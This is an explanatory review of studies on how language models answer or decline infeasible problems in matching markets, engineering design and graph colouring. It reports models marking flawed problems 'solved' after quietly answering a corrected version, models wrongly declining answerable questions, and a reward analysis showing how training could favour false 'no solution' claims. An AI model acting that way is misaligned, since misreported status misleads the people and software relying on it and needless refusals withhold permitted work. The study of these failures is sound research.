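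Adding an answer option can lower accuracy on answerable questions as much as adding a caution. In another test, the prompt lists a person's preferences between pairs of items, such as "A over B" and "B over C", and asks which of two items the person prefers. The question is answerable if a chain of comparisons links the two items. With 100 items, 150 comparisons and chains of length nine, Claude answered every linked question correctly in an open-ended format. When the researchers switched to multiple choice with a "not enough information" option, it answered only 33% of them correctly, while its score on unlinked pairs rose from 0% to 100%.

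With the same option, Gemini kept its perfect score on linked pairs, and its score on unlinked pairs rose from 50% to 100%. For Claude, by contrast, the option replaced many errors of one kind with errors of the other.

### Moving the threshold is different from telling the cases apart

Suppose a model in effect scores each instance on how infeasible it appears, and answers "none" when the score passes a threshold. A prompt can lower that threshold, which makes the model answer "none" more often on both infeasible and feasible instances. If the model instead gets better at telling the two apart, it can detect more infeasible instances without making more false claims.

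Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, measures the two separately. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents decline tasks they should not carry out, uses its standard formulas:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the detection rate and *F* is the false-claim rate. *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity *d′* measures how well the model separates the two kinds of case. The criterion *c* is the threshold for answering "none", and it falls as the model gives that answer more readily.

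The following values come from applying the formulas to the figures for gpt-oss-120b on pairs of dishes, with "I cannot tell" replacing "none exists". The calculation treats every wrong reply to an answerable question as "I cannot tell", which may overstate *F*.

| Prompt | *H* (%) | *F* (%) | *H* − *F* (points) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 37 | 17 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
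| General caution | 63 | 27 | 37 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Specific caution | 93 | 73 | 20 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Worked examples | 83 | 3 | 80 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

Multiple choice and the two cautions have no clear effect on sensitivity, since the differences are well within chance for 30 questions of each kind. They mainly change how willing a model is to decline to answer, from reluctant to very ready. The worked examples raise sensitivity by more than chance would explain. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that prompting only moves a model along a trade-off between answering too often and declining too often. Their figures support this for the cautions, but not for gpt-oss-120b with examples of the right kind.

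The calculation also shows a weakness in discrimination as a measure, because a model that never says "none" scores zero even if it could tell feasible from infeasible instances under another prompt. Gemini's discrimination on strong stability at *n* = 10 fell from 60 points to zero when the prompt no longer gave it permission to say "none". Nothing suggests that it had become worse at the underlying problem, since it solved more feasible instances than before.

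Experiments on other tasks have also found that wording mainly affects the criterion, not sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models to judge whether texts were written by AI, and raised the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%. The criterion moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, each time towards answering "AI", while sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Including a sentence about the share, or changing the order of the answer options, also acted mainly on the criterion. If this carries over to matching, permitting an empty answer would, by suggesting that one may be correct, shift the criterion even for a model that already had an acceptable way to say "none".

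Small differences in phrasing can matter as much as the content of an instruction. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the researchers told models to decline questions unless their confidence exceeded a stated level. A prompt they had used for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%. Of 20 paraphrases of that prompt, 13 made Gemma decline more than 80% of questions when the prompt required full confidence.

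*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models declined 34.5% of answerable questions and 85.1% of those whose correct label was "unknown". A refusal is therefore still some evidence that the correct label is "unknown", but a user who took every refusal at face value would wrongly give up on about a third of the answerable questions.

Moving a model's criterion, its threshold for acting, does not seem to be enough to change its sensitivity. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) tested when models choose to act. Steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, moved the criterion, while training on answers computed by a fixed rule raised sensitivity.

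### Noticing a flaw and still reporting "solved"

In the matching experiment, a prompt without the permission gives the model no agreed way to report that a problem is infeasible. Two engineering studies from October 2026 always provide one by requiring every full answer to include a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". Many models still reported "solved" for impossible problems.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a consistent version and a flawed version that differs in one value or assumption, such as a load beyond the point where the beam collapses. Two independent solvers confirmed that every flawed version is physically impossible. The prompt included no warning that some problems might be flawed. A reply counted as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or it left out a required answer.

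Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems, while Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at solving problems does not explain these differences. Opus 4.8 solved more of 25 separate problems than GPT-5.5 did (19 versus 16) but rejected far fewer flawed ones (7 versus 28).

Models sometimes noticed the flaw in a problem but still did not reject it. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. The loads lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but the flawed version includes a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downwards. Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading contradicted the stated mechanics, set it aside, calculated the correct lift and marked the problem as solved.

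Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 then answered a corrected problem. Six of those 11 mentioned the correction in a field reserved for the model's reasons, and the other five only in the surrounding prose. An engineer who reads such a reply may find it useful, but software that reads only the status passes the original problem on as solved.

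Older models failed in other ways. On 14 of the 30 problems, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of the replies that failed to reject the problem, but in 5 of those it gave numbers for the state that could not exist. AI raters assigned these categories without knowing which model wrote each reply. They agreed closely with each other, but no human checked their labels.

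As with an empty answer in matching, a rejection alone is little evidence that a model found a flaw. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 consistent ones, each time citing the difficulty of calculating by hand, so its discrimination was −13 points. The other 13 models named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

The researchers then retested four models from one provider, replacing the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the flawed problems. But here too, the explicit invitation to look for defects had a drawback, because three models solved fewer of the consistent problems.

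### Asking only whether a design is possible

For the beams and spinning disks in their next study, Yang and Wang measured how far each design lay from failure. If *c* is now the calculated limit, at which the beam collapses or the disk bursts, and *d* the stated load or speed, the margin is

*m* = *d*/*c* − 1.

If a beam has a limit of 2.0 and a stated load factor of 2.2, the margin is +10% and the design is impossible. The researchers used margins of 0.01% to 30% on either side of the limit and made 4,860 calls. They also asked for the limits in separate questions.

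Three models could calculate the beam limits but rarely acted on them. Opus 5 rejected 1 of 20 impossible beams, Opus 4.8 rejected none, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 2, although each solved at least 19 of the 20 possible ones. When asked for the limits separately, all 12 models had median errors of at most 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% violation. Poor arithmetic therefore does not explain why the three accepted loads 10% to 30% above the collapse load.

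The form of the question explains part of this behavior. Each beam problem asks for four quantities. Three have valid answers whatever the stated load, but the fourth, the bending moment left after loading and unloading, has no value if the load exceeds the collapse load. The model gives one status for the whole reply, so "cannot solve" also discards the three valid answers. The ordinary prompt tells the model to decline only if it "cannot give a valid answer".

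To test the effect of this rule, Yang and Wang gave Opus 5 the same 40 beams with three sets of instructions. Under the ordinary rule, it rejected 3 of the 20 impossible beams. It rejected 10 when the rule was reworded to tell it to decline if any requested quantity had no valid value, and 14 when the prompt asked for a separate status for each quantity. It did not wrongly reject any beam under any of the instructions. The advantage of separate statuses over the reworded rule did not replicate on new designs. Separate statuses led to four more rejections on new beams, which could be chance, and to fewer on new disks.

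The researchers also tested whether models accept impossible beams in order to keep their other valid answers. If they do, asking for more valid answers should make rejection rarer. The researchers predicted that Opus 5's rejections would fall by at least 30 percentage points, but they rose from 14 of 20 with no additional answers to 18 of 20 with three. The structure of the status therefore matters, but the test did not support this explanation of why.

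Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash made no mistakes when asked a much simpler question, which was only whether a structure could reach the stated load or speed without failing. Yang and Wang tested Opus 5 on 40 new beams and 40 new disks, and Gemini on the beams alone. Half of each set was impossible. When the models gave full answers under the reworded rule, Opus 5 accepted 21 of the same 40 impossible designs and Gemini accepted 6 of its 20.

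When OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna had to give full answers, it wrongly declined between 10 and 13 of the 20 possible disks. When asked only about feasibility, it declined none of them and rejected 14 of the 20 impossible ones. The model must have distinguished possible from impossible disks better with the shorter question, because a lower threshold for rejection would have led to more wrong rejections of possible disks.

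Paying the model, in words, to be careful had less consistent effects. One prompt offered +1 point for a correct answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9,

which is positive only when *p* exceeds 90%. With this prompt, Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks instead of 5, and Opus 5 all 18 instead of 9, without false alarms. Only the gain for Opus 4.8 remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Haiku 5.5 reacted by declining 16 of the 20 possible beams.

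The newest models needed none of these changes. With the ordinary prompt, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol each rejected all 70 impossible designs in the main and fine-margin tests and wrongly declined none of the 70 possible ones. GPT-6-Astra failed to reject one impossible design. The effect of wording on one generation of models may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the next.

### Would the same question help with matching?

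A separate feasibility question works when a model can do the necessary calculation but does not use the result in its full answer. When asked for the limits, the models calculated them almost exactly. If the question is only about feasibility, the model just has to make the comparison with the limit, and it does not have to choose between that result and other answers when it reports a single status.

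In a matching market, deciding whether a super stable matching exists takes nearly all the work of finding one, because Irving's algorithm uses the same deletions for both. On the 30 large feasible instances for super stability, GPT-5.2 solved 0 when the prompt allowed it to say that no matching exists, and 1 when it didn't. There is little sign that the model found correct matchings but failed to report them, so a shorter question would probably change how often it answers "none" more than how often it is right.

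The small markets look more promising. GPT-5.2 could solve most of them, and the permission alone led it to make many correct claims that it otherwise did not make. A direct question might have the same effect while leaving less to the model's choice of format, but it might also encourage the model to answer "no" when an instance is hard. That is not inevitable, since no model chose "none of the above" on a feasible instance when Hosseini and colleagues asked it to select from ready-made candidates.

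Even within engineering, the evidence covers only beams and disks with one calculable limit each. The beam on a bed that cannot pull on it is closer to a search problem, because a solver has to work out which parts of the beam touch the bed before it can tell that the gauge reading is wrong. Yang and Wang did not ask the models about feasibility alone for that problem.

The existing matching instances could be used to test this directly by asking models only whether a matching exists. The experiments so far have instead asked them to construct or select one. If the engineering result carries over, a yes-or-no question should raise sensitivity at *n* = 10, where GPT-5.2 can do the calculation, but mostly move the threshold at *n* = 30. If sensitivity also rose at *n* = 30, that would mean the models work out more about whether a solution exists than their matchings show.

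## How do models arrive at a false "no solution"?

A reply of "none exists" looks the same whether the model proved it, gave up or misread the problem. Studies of models' errors and explanations suggest that a model can reach that answer wrongly in four ways. It can stop searching too early, name a proof method without carrying it out, reason correctly from a misread preference, or add a constraint that the prompt does not contain. There is direct evidence of early stopping and invented constraints, though from simpler tasks than matching. The evidence that models name a method without carrying it out is partial. The idea that they misread preferences is an inference from how fragile their proofs are, and any role for training is conjecture.

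The main evidence for matching and housing markets is a set of 720 replies in which GPT-5.2 described its own approach. Hosseini and colleagues told the model to answer first and then "briefly explain" what it had done, so the explanations are after-the-fact summaries, and the reasoning behind the answers stayed hidden. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, extracted the named algorithm, any forced assignments and the final claim from each explanation, and a program separately checked the answers. Half of the markets were feasible, but the researchers quote none of the arguments behind the false claims that these had no solution.

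### Stopping the search too early

The clearest case comes from the earlier task in which a model must find a chain of comparisons between two items or reply that nobody can tell. To rule out a chain, the model must mark everything ranked below the first item, then everything ranked below those items, and so on until it finds nothing new, and then do the same from the second item. Each pass uses each comparison at most once. The model has shown that no chain exists only if both passes finish without reaching the other item.

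With 100 items and 150 comparisons, GPT-5.2 recognised 97% of the unlinked pairs but answered only 17% of the linked ones correctly. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 100% and 23%. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the low scores on linked pairs to the models ending their searches too early and answering "incomparable". Both models sometimes missed chains they had found when the prompt contained fewer comparisons.

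In matching markets, GPT-5.2 described a similar search for strongly stable matchings. It fixed one or two pairs that seemed unavoidable, ran deferred acceptance with ties broken arbitrarily, then looked for blocking pairs and swapped partners to remove them. The search usually found a strongly stable matching with ten agents on each side, but only about a third of the time with thirty. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the drop to the swaps, each of which tends to create a new blocking pair in a larger market.

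A market with three agents on each side shows how repairs can fail even though a solution exists.

| Agent | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A1 | B1, B3, B2 |
| A2 | B1, B2 and B3 tied |
| A3 | B1, B3, B2 |
| B1 | A2, A1, A3 |
| B2 | A1, A3, A2 |
| B3 | A1, A2, A3 |

Suppose the model breaks A2's tie in favour of B2 and lets the A-agents propose. Deferred acceptance then gives A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3. This matching is weakly stable but not strongly stable, because B1 strictly prefers A2 to A1, and A2 is indifferent between B1 and B2. Each repair matches a blocking pair and then matches their former partners to each other.

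| Repairs so far | Matching | Blocking pair to repair next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3 | A2 and B1 |
| 1 | A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3 | A2 and B3 |
| 2 | A1–B2, A2–B3, A3–B1 | A1 and B3 |
| 3 | A1–B3, A2–B2, A3–B1 | A1 and B1 |
| 4 | A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3 | A2 and B1 |

After four repairs the search is back where it started, even though A1–B3, A2–B1, A3–B2 is strongly stable. A1 and B3 also blocked the matching at the second repair, and joining them then would have reached this strongly stable matching. Repairs also loop forever in the earlier two-by-two market, where both A-agents want B1 and the B-agents are indifferent, but that market has no strongly stable matching. A loop can therefore occur whether or not a strongly stable matching exists, so failing to find one this way doesn't justify a model's report that "none exists".

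Hosseini and colleagues think that permission to return an empty answer led GPT-5.2 to do so on large feasible markets when it could have kept repairing the matching. It is hard to say how often this happened, because the gap of five solved instances between the two prompts could be chance. In 13 of the 60 replies on large feasible markets, the final matching was not even weakly stable, although deferred acceptance alone would have guaranteed weak stability. Either the repairs undid that property or the model had already made mistakes while running deferred acceptance. The 2025 study of matching markets traced failures in running that algorithm to small errors that build up from step to step.

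### Naming a method without carrying it out

For super stability, GPT-5.2 usually named a method that can prove that no solution exists. It called this "Irving–Manlove", after Robert Irving and David Manlove, whose paper *The Stable Roommates Problem with Ties* (2002) extended Irving's algorithm for two-sided markets to the problem of pairing up roommates. The two-sided version is the one already applied to the two tiny markets. A-agents propose to everyone tied at the top of their remaining lists. A B-agent deletes everyone she ranks below a proposer, and if she holds two proposals from the same tie, she deletes the whole tie. An empty list proves that no super stable matching exists.

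To see why, take the first deletion that removes a pair belonging to some super stable matching, and suppose that a B-agent, B1, deleted A2, her partner in that matching, because she had a proposal from A1, whom she ranks higher. A1 proposed to B1 because she was at the top of his remaining list, and no earlier deletion had removed a partner he could have in a super stable matching. He therefore likes B1 at least as much as his partner in that matching, while B1 strictly prefers him to A2. So A1 and B1 block the matching, which contradicts its super stability.

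Deleting a whole tie is safe for a similar reason. If B1 holds tied proposals from A1 and A2 and ends up with anyone in that tie, at least one of the two proposers is not her partner. Neither she nor that proposer would lose anything by pairing up, so they block the matching under super stability. Since no deletion removes a possible partner, an agent with an empty list has none.

In the three-by-three market above, the method needs five deletions. A1 proposes to B1, who deletes A3. A2 proposes to all three B-agents, after which B1 deletes A1 and B3 deletes A3. A1 then proposes to B3, who deletes A2, and A3 proposes to B2, who also deletes A2. The remaining pairs, A1–B3, A2–B1 and A3–B2, form the solution that the repairs kept failing to reach. It is super stable as well as strongly stable.

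GPT-5.2 seems to have skipped these deletions in the larger markets. With ten agents on each side, it described how the deletions narrowed the lists, and it usually found a super stable matching when one existed. With thirty on each side, it found one in only 1 of 60 replies. Hosseini and colleagues report that it still named the method but typically just asserted the outcome. Claiming that a list became empty doesn't prove anything if the deletions weren't carried out. When GPT-5.2 wrote code for even larger markets, it left out the rule about tied proposals.

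This evidence is weaker because the prompt asked for a brief explanation of the approach. A short summary can omit steps that the model carried out, and it could not list the hundreds of deletions that a large market may need. But GPT-5.2 gave more specific explanations in the small markets under the same instruction. A correct run on a feasible instance would also have ended in a matching, so the near-total failure on large feasible markets shows that GPT-5.2 did not complete the method correctly there, whatever it did in its hidden reasoning.

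Hosseini and colleagues suggest that a model's familiarity with an algorithm from its training data matters more than the algorithm's computational difficulty. That could explain why a model can name a specialised method but carries it out badly. Their suggestion remains a guess because they did not measure how often each method appears in the training data.

#### A shortcut that ends in an allocation

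In housing markets, a similar shortcut leads to the opposite error, because Top Trading Cycles always returns an allocation, whether or not it is in the strict core. GPT-5.2 used this procedure on all the feasible strict-core instances. The hard part is choosing which house an owner should point to when several are tied. In the small markets, GPT-5.2 often chose among tied houses so that a longer trading cycle could close, and most of its allocations were in the strict core. In the larger markets, half of its allocations exactly matched the result of always taking the first house listed in a tie, and none of these were in the strict core.

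The researchers attribute the early success to the flexible choice of ties, which they report worked in 29 of 30 cases at the small size. But they labeled a choice flexible when the allocation differed from the mechanical result and was in the strict core, so the definition almost guarantees a high success rate. The mechanical rule's failure in the larger markets is better evidence.

### A valid proof from a misread preference

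When GPT-5.2 argued that no solution existed, it often used a chain of forced assignments. At each step, it argued that a particular assignment was unavoidable because any alternative would let someone upset the outcome. If two forced assignments conflict, no solution exists. In one small housing market, the model argued that owner A8 must receive house C2, since A8 could otherwise get it through a trade with three other owners that left none of them worse off. It used a similar trade to argue that A4 must also receive C2. Since only one of them can have the house, the model concluded that the strict core was empty.

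The three-by-three market shows how easily such a proof can go wrong. Its chain for strong stability runs as follows:

1. B1 likes A2 best, and A2 is indifferent between all three B-agents. If B1 had any other partner, she and A2 would block, so A2 must be with B1.
2. With B1 taken, A1's best remaining option is B3, who likes A1 best. If they were apart, they would block, so A1 must be with B3.
3. That leaves A3 with B2, and a check of the other pairs finds no block.

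Suppose that a model swaps the first two names on B3's list and reads it as A2, A1, A3. By the reasoning in step 1, A2 must then be matched with B3 as well as B1. An agent can have only one partner, so the model concludes that no strongly stable matching exists. This conclusion follows validly from the misread list but is false for the market in the prompt, so a reader who checks only the logic will not notice the error.

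Are models likely to misread a list? When asked for one fact at a time, GPT-5.2 rarely did. In a test with 50 items, it answered all 120 questions about which item held a given position, where an item ranked, which of two items came first and how four items compared. That record is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3% per question, by the Wilson interval. Even a rate of 1% would matter in a long proof. If an argument relies on thirty separate readings and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one misreading is

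1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

Some misreadings would be harmless because they concern agents whose order doesn't affect the proof. But a model may confuse names more often when working through a long argument than when answering a single question.

GPT-5.2's chains that reached true conclusions on infeasible instances may still contain misreadings, because any chain ending in "none exists" is correct on an infeasible instance. Measuring how often misreadings cause false claims would require checking each step of the explanations for feasible instances against the lists in the prompt.

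### Adding constraints that the prompt does not contain

Researchers have traced this route in more detail, though in graph colouring and with models that are now several generations old. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines called edges, and the task is to colour the points so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Suppose four points are joined in a square. Two colours are enough, because they can alternate around the square. If a model wrongly adds an edge across the diagonal, three of the points are all joined to one another, and two colours are no longer enough. The model can then correctly prove that the altered graph has no two-colour solution, even though the original graph has one.

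Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, tested six models: OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta. The main test used 500 graphs, each with eight points to be coloured using four colours, and 306 of them had a valid colouring. The prompts listed every edge. The researchers gave each model every graph five times as a mathematical problem and five times as a story about friends choosing shirts.

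Most errors were false claims that a colouring was impossible, except with Grok at high effort, which made only five errors. Claude did worst, with errors on more than 10% of the colourable graphs in the mathematical version and more than 20% in the story version. At high effort, o3-mini made no errors in the mathematical version and two in the story version.

The researchers searched the models' reasoning for invented edges, meaning edges that were not in the prompt. Where a model did not show its reasoning, they used the explanation that came with its answer, if that was detailed enough. The invented edges would have made the verdict correct for 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 false verdicts in the mathematical version and 15 of Gemini's 16 in the story. The same was true for only 17 of 143 from Grok at low effort in the mathematical version, so invented edges do not explain every false verdict.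 The search probably missed some invented edges, so the true counts may be higher. Models also invented edges without reaching a false verdict, sometimes because they noticed the mistake and corrected it.

An invented edge in a model's explanation might be a by-product of an error made elsewhere, so Heyman and Zylberberg ran a test that did not depend on the explanations. They had noticed that models most often invented the edge between the last two points, 6 and 7. They generated 400 colourable graphs with many edges, and another 400 of the same kind that lacked the edge 6–7 and would become uncolourable if it were added. Error rates were higher on the first new set than on the original colourable graphs in almost all cases, and higher again on the second set.

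The second rise is stronger evidence because both new sets had the same numbers of edges. But graphs that one extra edge can make unsolvable may still be harder in general. A stricter control would have used the same construction with an edge that models rarely invent, such as one between low-numbered points.

Their results also count against early stopping as the main cause in this task. The same researchers had earlier suspected that the models explored too few possible colourings. They retested this with o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on graphs with 19 or 20 edges. Some of these graphs are easy to colour one point at a time, while others usually force a solver to go back and change earlier choices. If poor exploration caused the errors, the second kind should have produced more of them, but it produced fewer when the number of edges was the same.

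More reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On graphs with twelve points and six colours, o3-mini and Grok at high effort went wrong in up to a few percent of cases, again mostly by declaring colourable graphs impossible. In three of the four combinations of model and wording, most responses with this false verdict included an invented edge that would have made the verdict true. In all four, the most commonly invented edge was again the one between the last two points. Heyman and Zylberberg suspect, but did not test, that models confuse information from the prompt with statements from their own earlier reasoning, and that similar labels late in a sequence are easy to mix up.

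In graph colouring, adding an edge that isn't in the graph can only rule out colourings. This error can lead a model to claim falsely that no colouring exists, but it can't make an invalid colouring look valid. Overlooking a real edge has the opposite effect. In stable matching, misreading a preference can lead to a false claim either that no solution exists or that a matching is stable, because it can make a harmless pair appear to block the matching or hide a pair that does block it.

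Nobody has counted invented preferences in the matching replies. But in the task with chains of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes added facts. When no chain linked two items, they might assume that the user had made a typo and build a chain that the prompt did not support. This led them to give an unjustified answer rather than to claim wrongly that there was none.

### Could training reward a false "none"?

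Reasoning models learn partly from rewards for answers that a program can check. Suppose a training set includes some infeasible problems, and the reward is 1 for a valid solution or a correct "none exists" and 0 for anything else. Let *q* be the probability that a problem is infeasible, as far as the model can tell, and *s* the model's chance of solving it if it is feasible. Answering "none" earns *q* on average, and attempting a solution earns (1 − *q*)*s*. "None" therefore pays better when

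*s* < *q*/(1 − *q*).

If *q*, the probability that a problem is infeasible, is 10%, answering "none" earns more expected reward whenever the model's chance of solving a feasible problem is below about 11%. If that chance were as low as GPT-5.2's on the large super stability instances, "none" would earn more even with *q* at only 2%. Rewarding correct infeasibility claims could therefore teach a model to make false ones on hard problems, even if the scoring has no errors.

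If every training problem has a solution, however, *q* is zero and "none" is never rewarded, so the model should learn to always propose a solution. Hosseini and colleagues suspect a similar effect, arguing that current training methods push models towards assuming that a solution exists. They also cite research in which training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. This could help explain why Claude never returned "none" for strong stability, but not why GPT-5.2 returned it for most of the large feasible markets under super stability.

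Both incentives could operate in the same model, and permission to give an empty answer could determine which one shows. The matching experiment can't test this because it used finished models, and Hosseini and colleagues leave open which parts of training are responsible. A direct test would train copies of one model on problems of equal difficulty, vary only the share of problems with no solution, and compare how often each copy outputs "none" on hard problems that have a solution.

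## When do models call an unstable answer stable?

Reasoning models seem most likely to call a matching stable by mistake when very few pairs block it. Older models without reasoning training instead called most stable matchings unstable. The evidence comes from the 2025 study, in which Hosseini and colleagues gave seven models a finished matching and everyone's preferences, then asked whether the matching was stable.

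The preferences contained no ties, and the markets had 10, 20 or 50 agents on each side. In half of the markets, preferences were random. In the other half, all agents on one side shared the same ranking, called a master list, which leaves only one stable matching. Each matching shown to the models was stable, was random, or had exactly one blocking pair. To make the last kind, the researchers took a stable matching and repeatedly swapped the partners of two randomly chosen agents until exactly one pair blocked the result. With 50 agents on each side, about 95 of the 100 agents in a random matching belong to a blocking pair, compared with 2 in a matching with one blocking pair.

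The table gives each model's share of correct verdicts on all 1,050 questions. The last column comes from a separate test with questions directly about the preference lists, such as whether an agent prefers one partner to another.

| Model | Correct verdicts on stability (%) | Correct answers about preferences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.8 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.4 | 58.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 75.0 | 96.9 |
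| DeepSeek-70B | 77.0 | 88.7 |
| o3-mini | 86.7 | 98.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4 | 99.7 |

The first two models were not trained for reasoning, and their scores are close to those of a program that always gives the same answer. The researchers do not state how many matchings of each kind they used, but the total is consistent with 300 that have one blocking pair, 300 random ones and 450 stable ones. On that mix, always answering "unstable" would score 57%.

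These two models called about 80% of the unstable matchings unstable, but they also called about 80% of the stable ones unstable, so their verdicts carried almost no information about whether a matching was stable.

Hosseini and colleagues read some of the replies and found that the two models often invented blocking pairs, which they attribute largely to misread preferences. But if the models had been even modestly good at finding blocking pairs, they should have called random matchings unstable more often than stable ones. In a random matching, two agents who are not matched to each other each prefer the other to their current partner with probability one half, so about a quarter of such pairs block. That is 22 or 23 blocking pairs on average with ten agents a side and more than 600 with fifty. Since the models called random and stable matchings unstable about equally often, either their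 reading of the lists was close to guesswork or the invented pairs only justified a verdict they would have given anyway.

The reasoning models recognised random matchings reliably but did significantly worse on matchings with at most one blocking pair. That category includes the stable matchings, so some of the errors in it are stable matchings called unstable. The overall scores still put an upper limit on how often the best models missed a single blocking pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 80 wrong verdicts, so even if all of them were on the 300 matchings with one blocking pair, it missed at most 27% of those. The same calculation gives at most 41% for DeepSeek-R1 and 47% for o3-mini. The true figure for o3-mini must be lower, because it also called some stable matchings unstable, more often with random preferences than with master lists.

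The percentages come from seven models that are all now out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated this test on models from 2026.

### Why a single blocking pair is easy to miss

An invented example shows how an incomplete check can work well on bad matchings and poorly on nearly stable ones. Suppose a checker examines a random 30% of the pairs and never misjudges a pair that it examines. It misses a lone blocking pair 70% of the time. If there are twenty blocking pairs, the chance of missing them all is about

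0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.08%.

A second hypothetical checker examines every pair but has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each one as blocking. With ten agents a side, there are 90 pairs to check, and it labels about 9% of stable matchings unstable. That error rate rises to 32% with twenty agents a side and 91% with fifty, where there are 2,450 pairs.

Real checkers can make both mistakes. Suppose one misses each genuine block with probability *u* and invents a block at each harmless pair with probability *f*. If *k* of the *N* pairs block the matching and the errors are independent, the checker calls the matching stable with probability

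*u*ᵏ(1 − *f*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ.

When *k* is large, the first factor is tiny unless *u* is close to 1, so the checker almost never approves a random matching. When *k* is 1, the first factor is *u*. Rechecking every suspected block lowers *f* and so prevents some false rejections of stable matchings, but doesn't catch blocks that the checker skipped.

A careful checker can also avoid most of the 2,450 comparisons. An agent can only join a blocking pair with someone it ranks above its current partner, and in a matching produced by deferred acceptance, the proposers have few such options. Each of those options is a proposal that failed. With random preferences and *n* agents a side, the expected number of proposals is at most

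*n*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*),

which is about 225 for *n* = 50. Fifty of them succeed, which leaves at most 175 pairs to check on average. With a 0.1% chance of inventing a block at each, the checker would condemn 16% of these matchings instead of 91%. How a model checks can therefore matter as much as how accurately it reads, although the study did not record which pairs the models examined.

Reasoning models are worst at judging nearly stable matchings. This matters most when a model checks its own work, because a fairly good model's draft is closer to stable than a random matching is. An average of 7% of agents were in blocking pairs in the matchings that Gemini 2.5 Pro constructed, compared with 12% for DeepSeek-R1, 20% for o3-mini, and 77% to 95% in random matchings.

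### Choosing from a menu

Models that have to construct a solution often give an empty answer to a solvable problem. In the 2026 study, that error disappeared when the models only had to choose from candidate solutions. Hosseini and colleagues gave the same four models the same instances of the strict core, strong stability and super stability, with four or five candidates in random order. Each candidate either met a different requirement, such as weak stability or the lowest total of everyone's ranks, or was a standard solution with one or two assignments swapped. The prompt named and defined the requested property. In one version, the last option was "none of the above".

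No model chose that option on any feasible instance. On the infeasible instances, where it was the right answer, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%, gpt-oss-120b 56% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%.

The table shows these figures alongside the results for constructing an answer when the model was allowed to leave it empty, combined over the three requirements and both market sizes. Each cell gives the percentage of infeasible instances on which the model answered "none", followed by the same percentage for feasible instances.

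| Model | Constructing an answer | Choosing from a menu |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61 / 23 | 61 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 / 19 | 59 / 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63 / 60 | 56 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 / 10 | 3 / 0 |

The feasible figures for constructing are again upper limits because they include garbled answers. Gemini's figures for constructing leave out the large strict-core instances.

GPT-5.2 correctly answered "none" about equally often in both tasks, but it never wrongly answered "none" when choosing from a menu that included "none of the above". The change was greatest for gpt-oss-120b, whose "none" answers were very unreliable when it had to construct an answer but always correct on the menu. In every remaining error on the menu, the model therefore chose a candidate that lacked the property it was supposed to have.

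#### Why the lean reverses

When a model has to construct an answer and its search fails, it has nothing to return, so "none" is the easiest answer to give. When it chooses from a menu of finished answers, it can always return one without searching. Answering "none" then takes more work, because the model must find a flaw in every candidate.

Suppose, again as an invented example, that a model overlooks the flaw in a bad candidate 10% of the time and sees a flaw in a good candidate 5% of the time. On an infeasible instance with five candidates, it rejects them all with probability

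0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

On a feasible instance, it rejects the one good candidate and the four bad ones with probability

0.05 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 3%.

A model with modest error rates therefore fails to identify many instances that have no solution, but rarely claims that a solvable instance has none. In practice, some candidates are easier to mistake for solutions than others, and one convincing near miss can account for most of the wrong picks.

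A bias against choosing "none of the above" could produce the same pattern. Claude chose it so rarely that this bias seems likely to be part of the explanation for its results, but a model that cannot detect the flaws would also choose it rarely. The results do not distinguish between these two explanations for any of the models.

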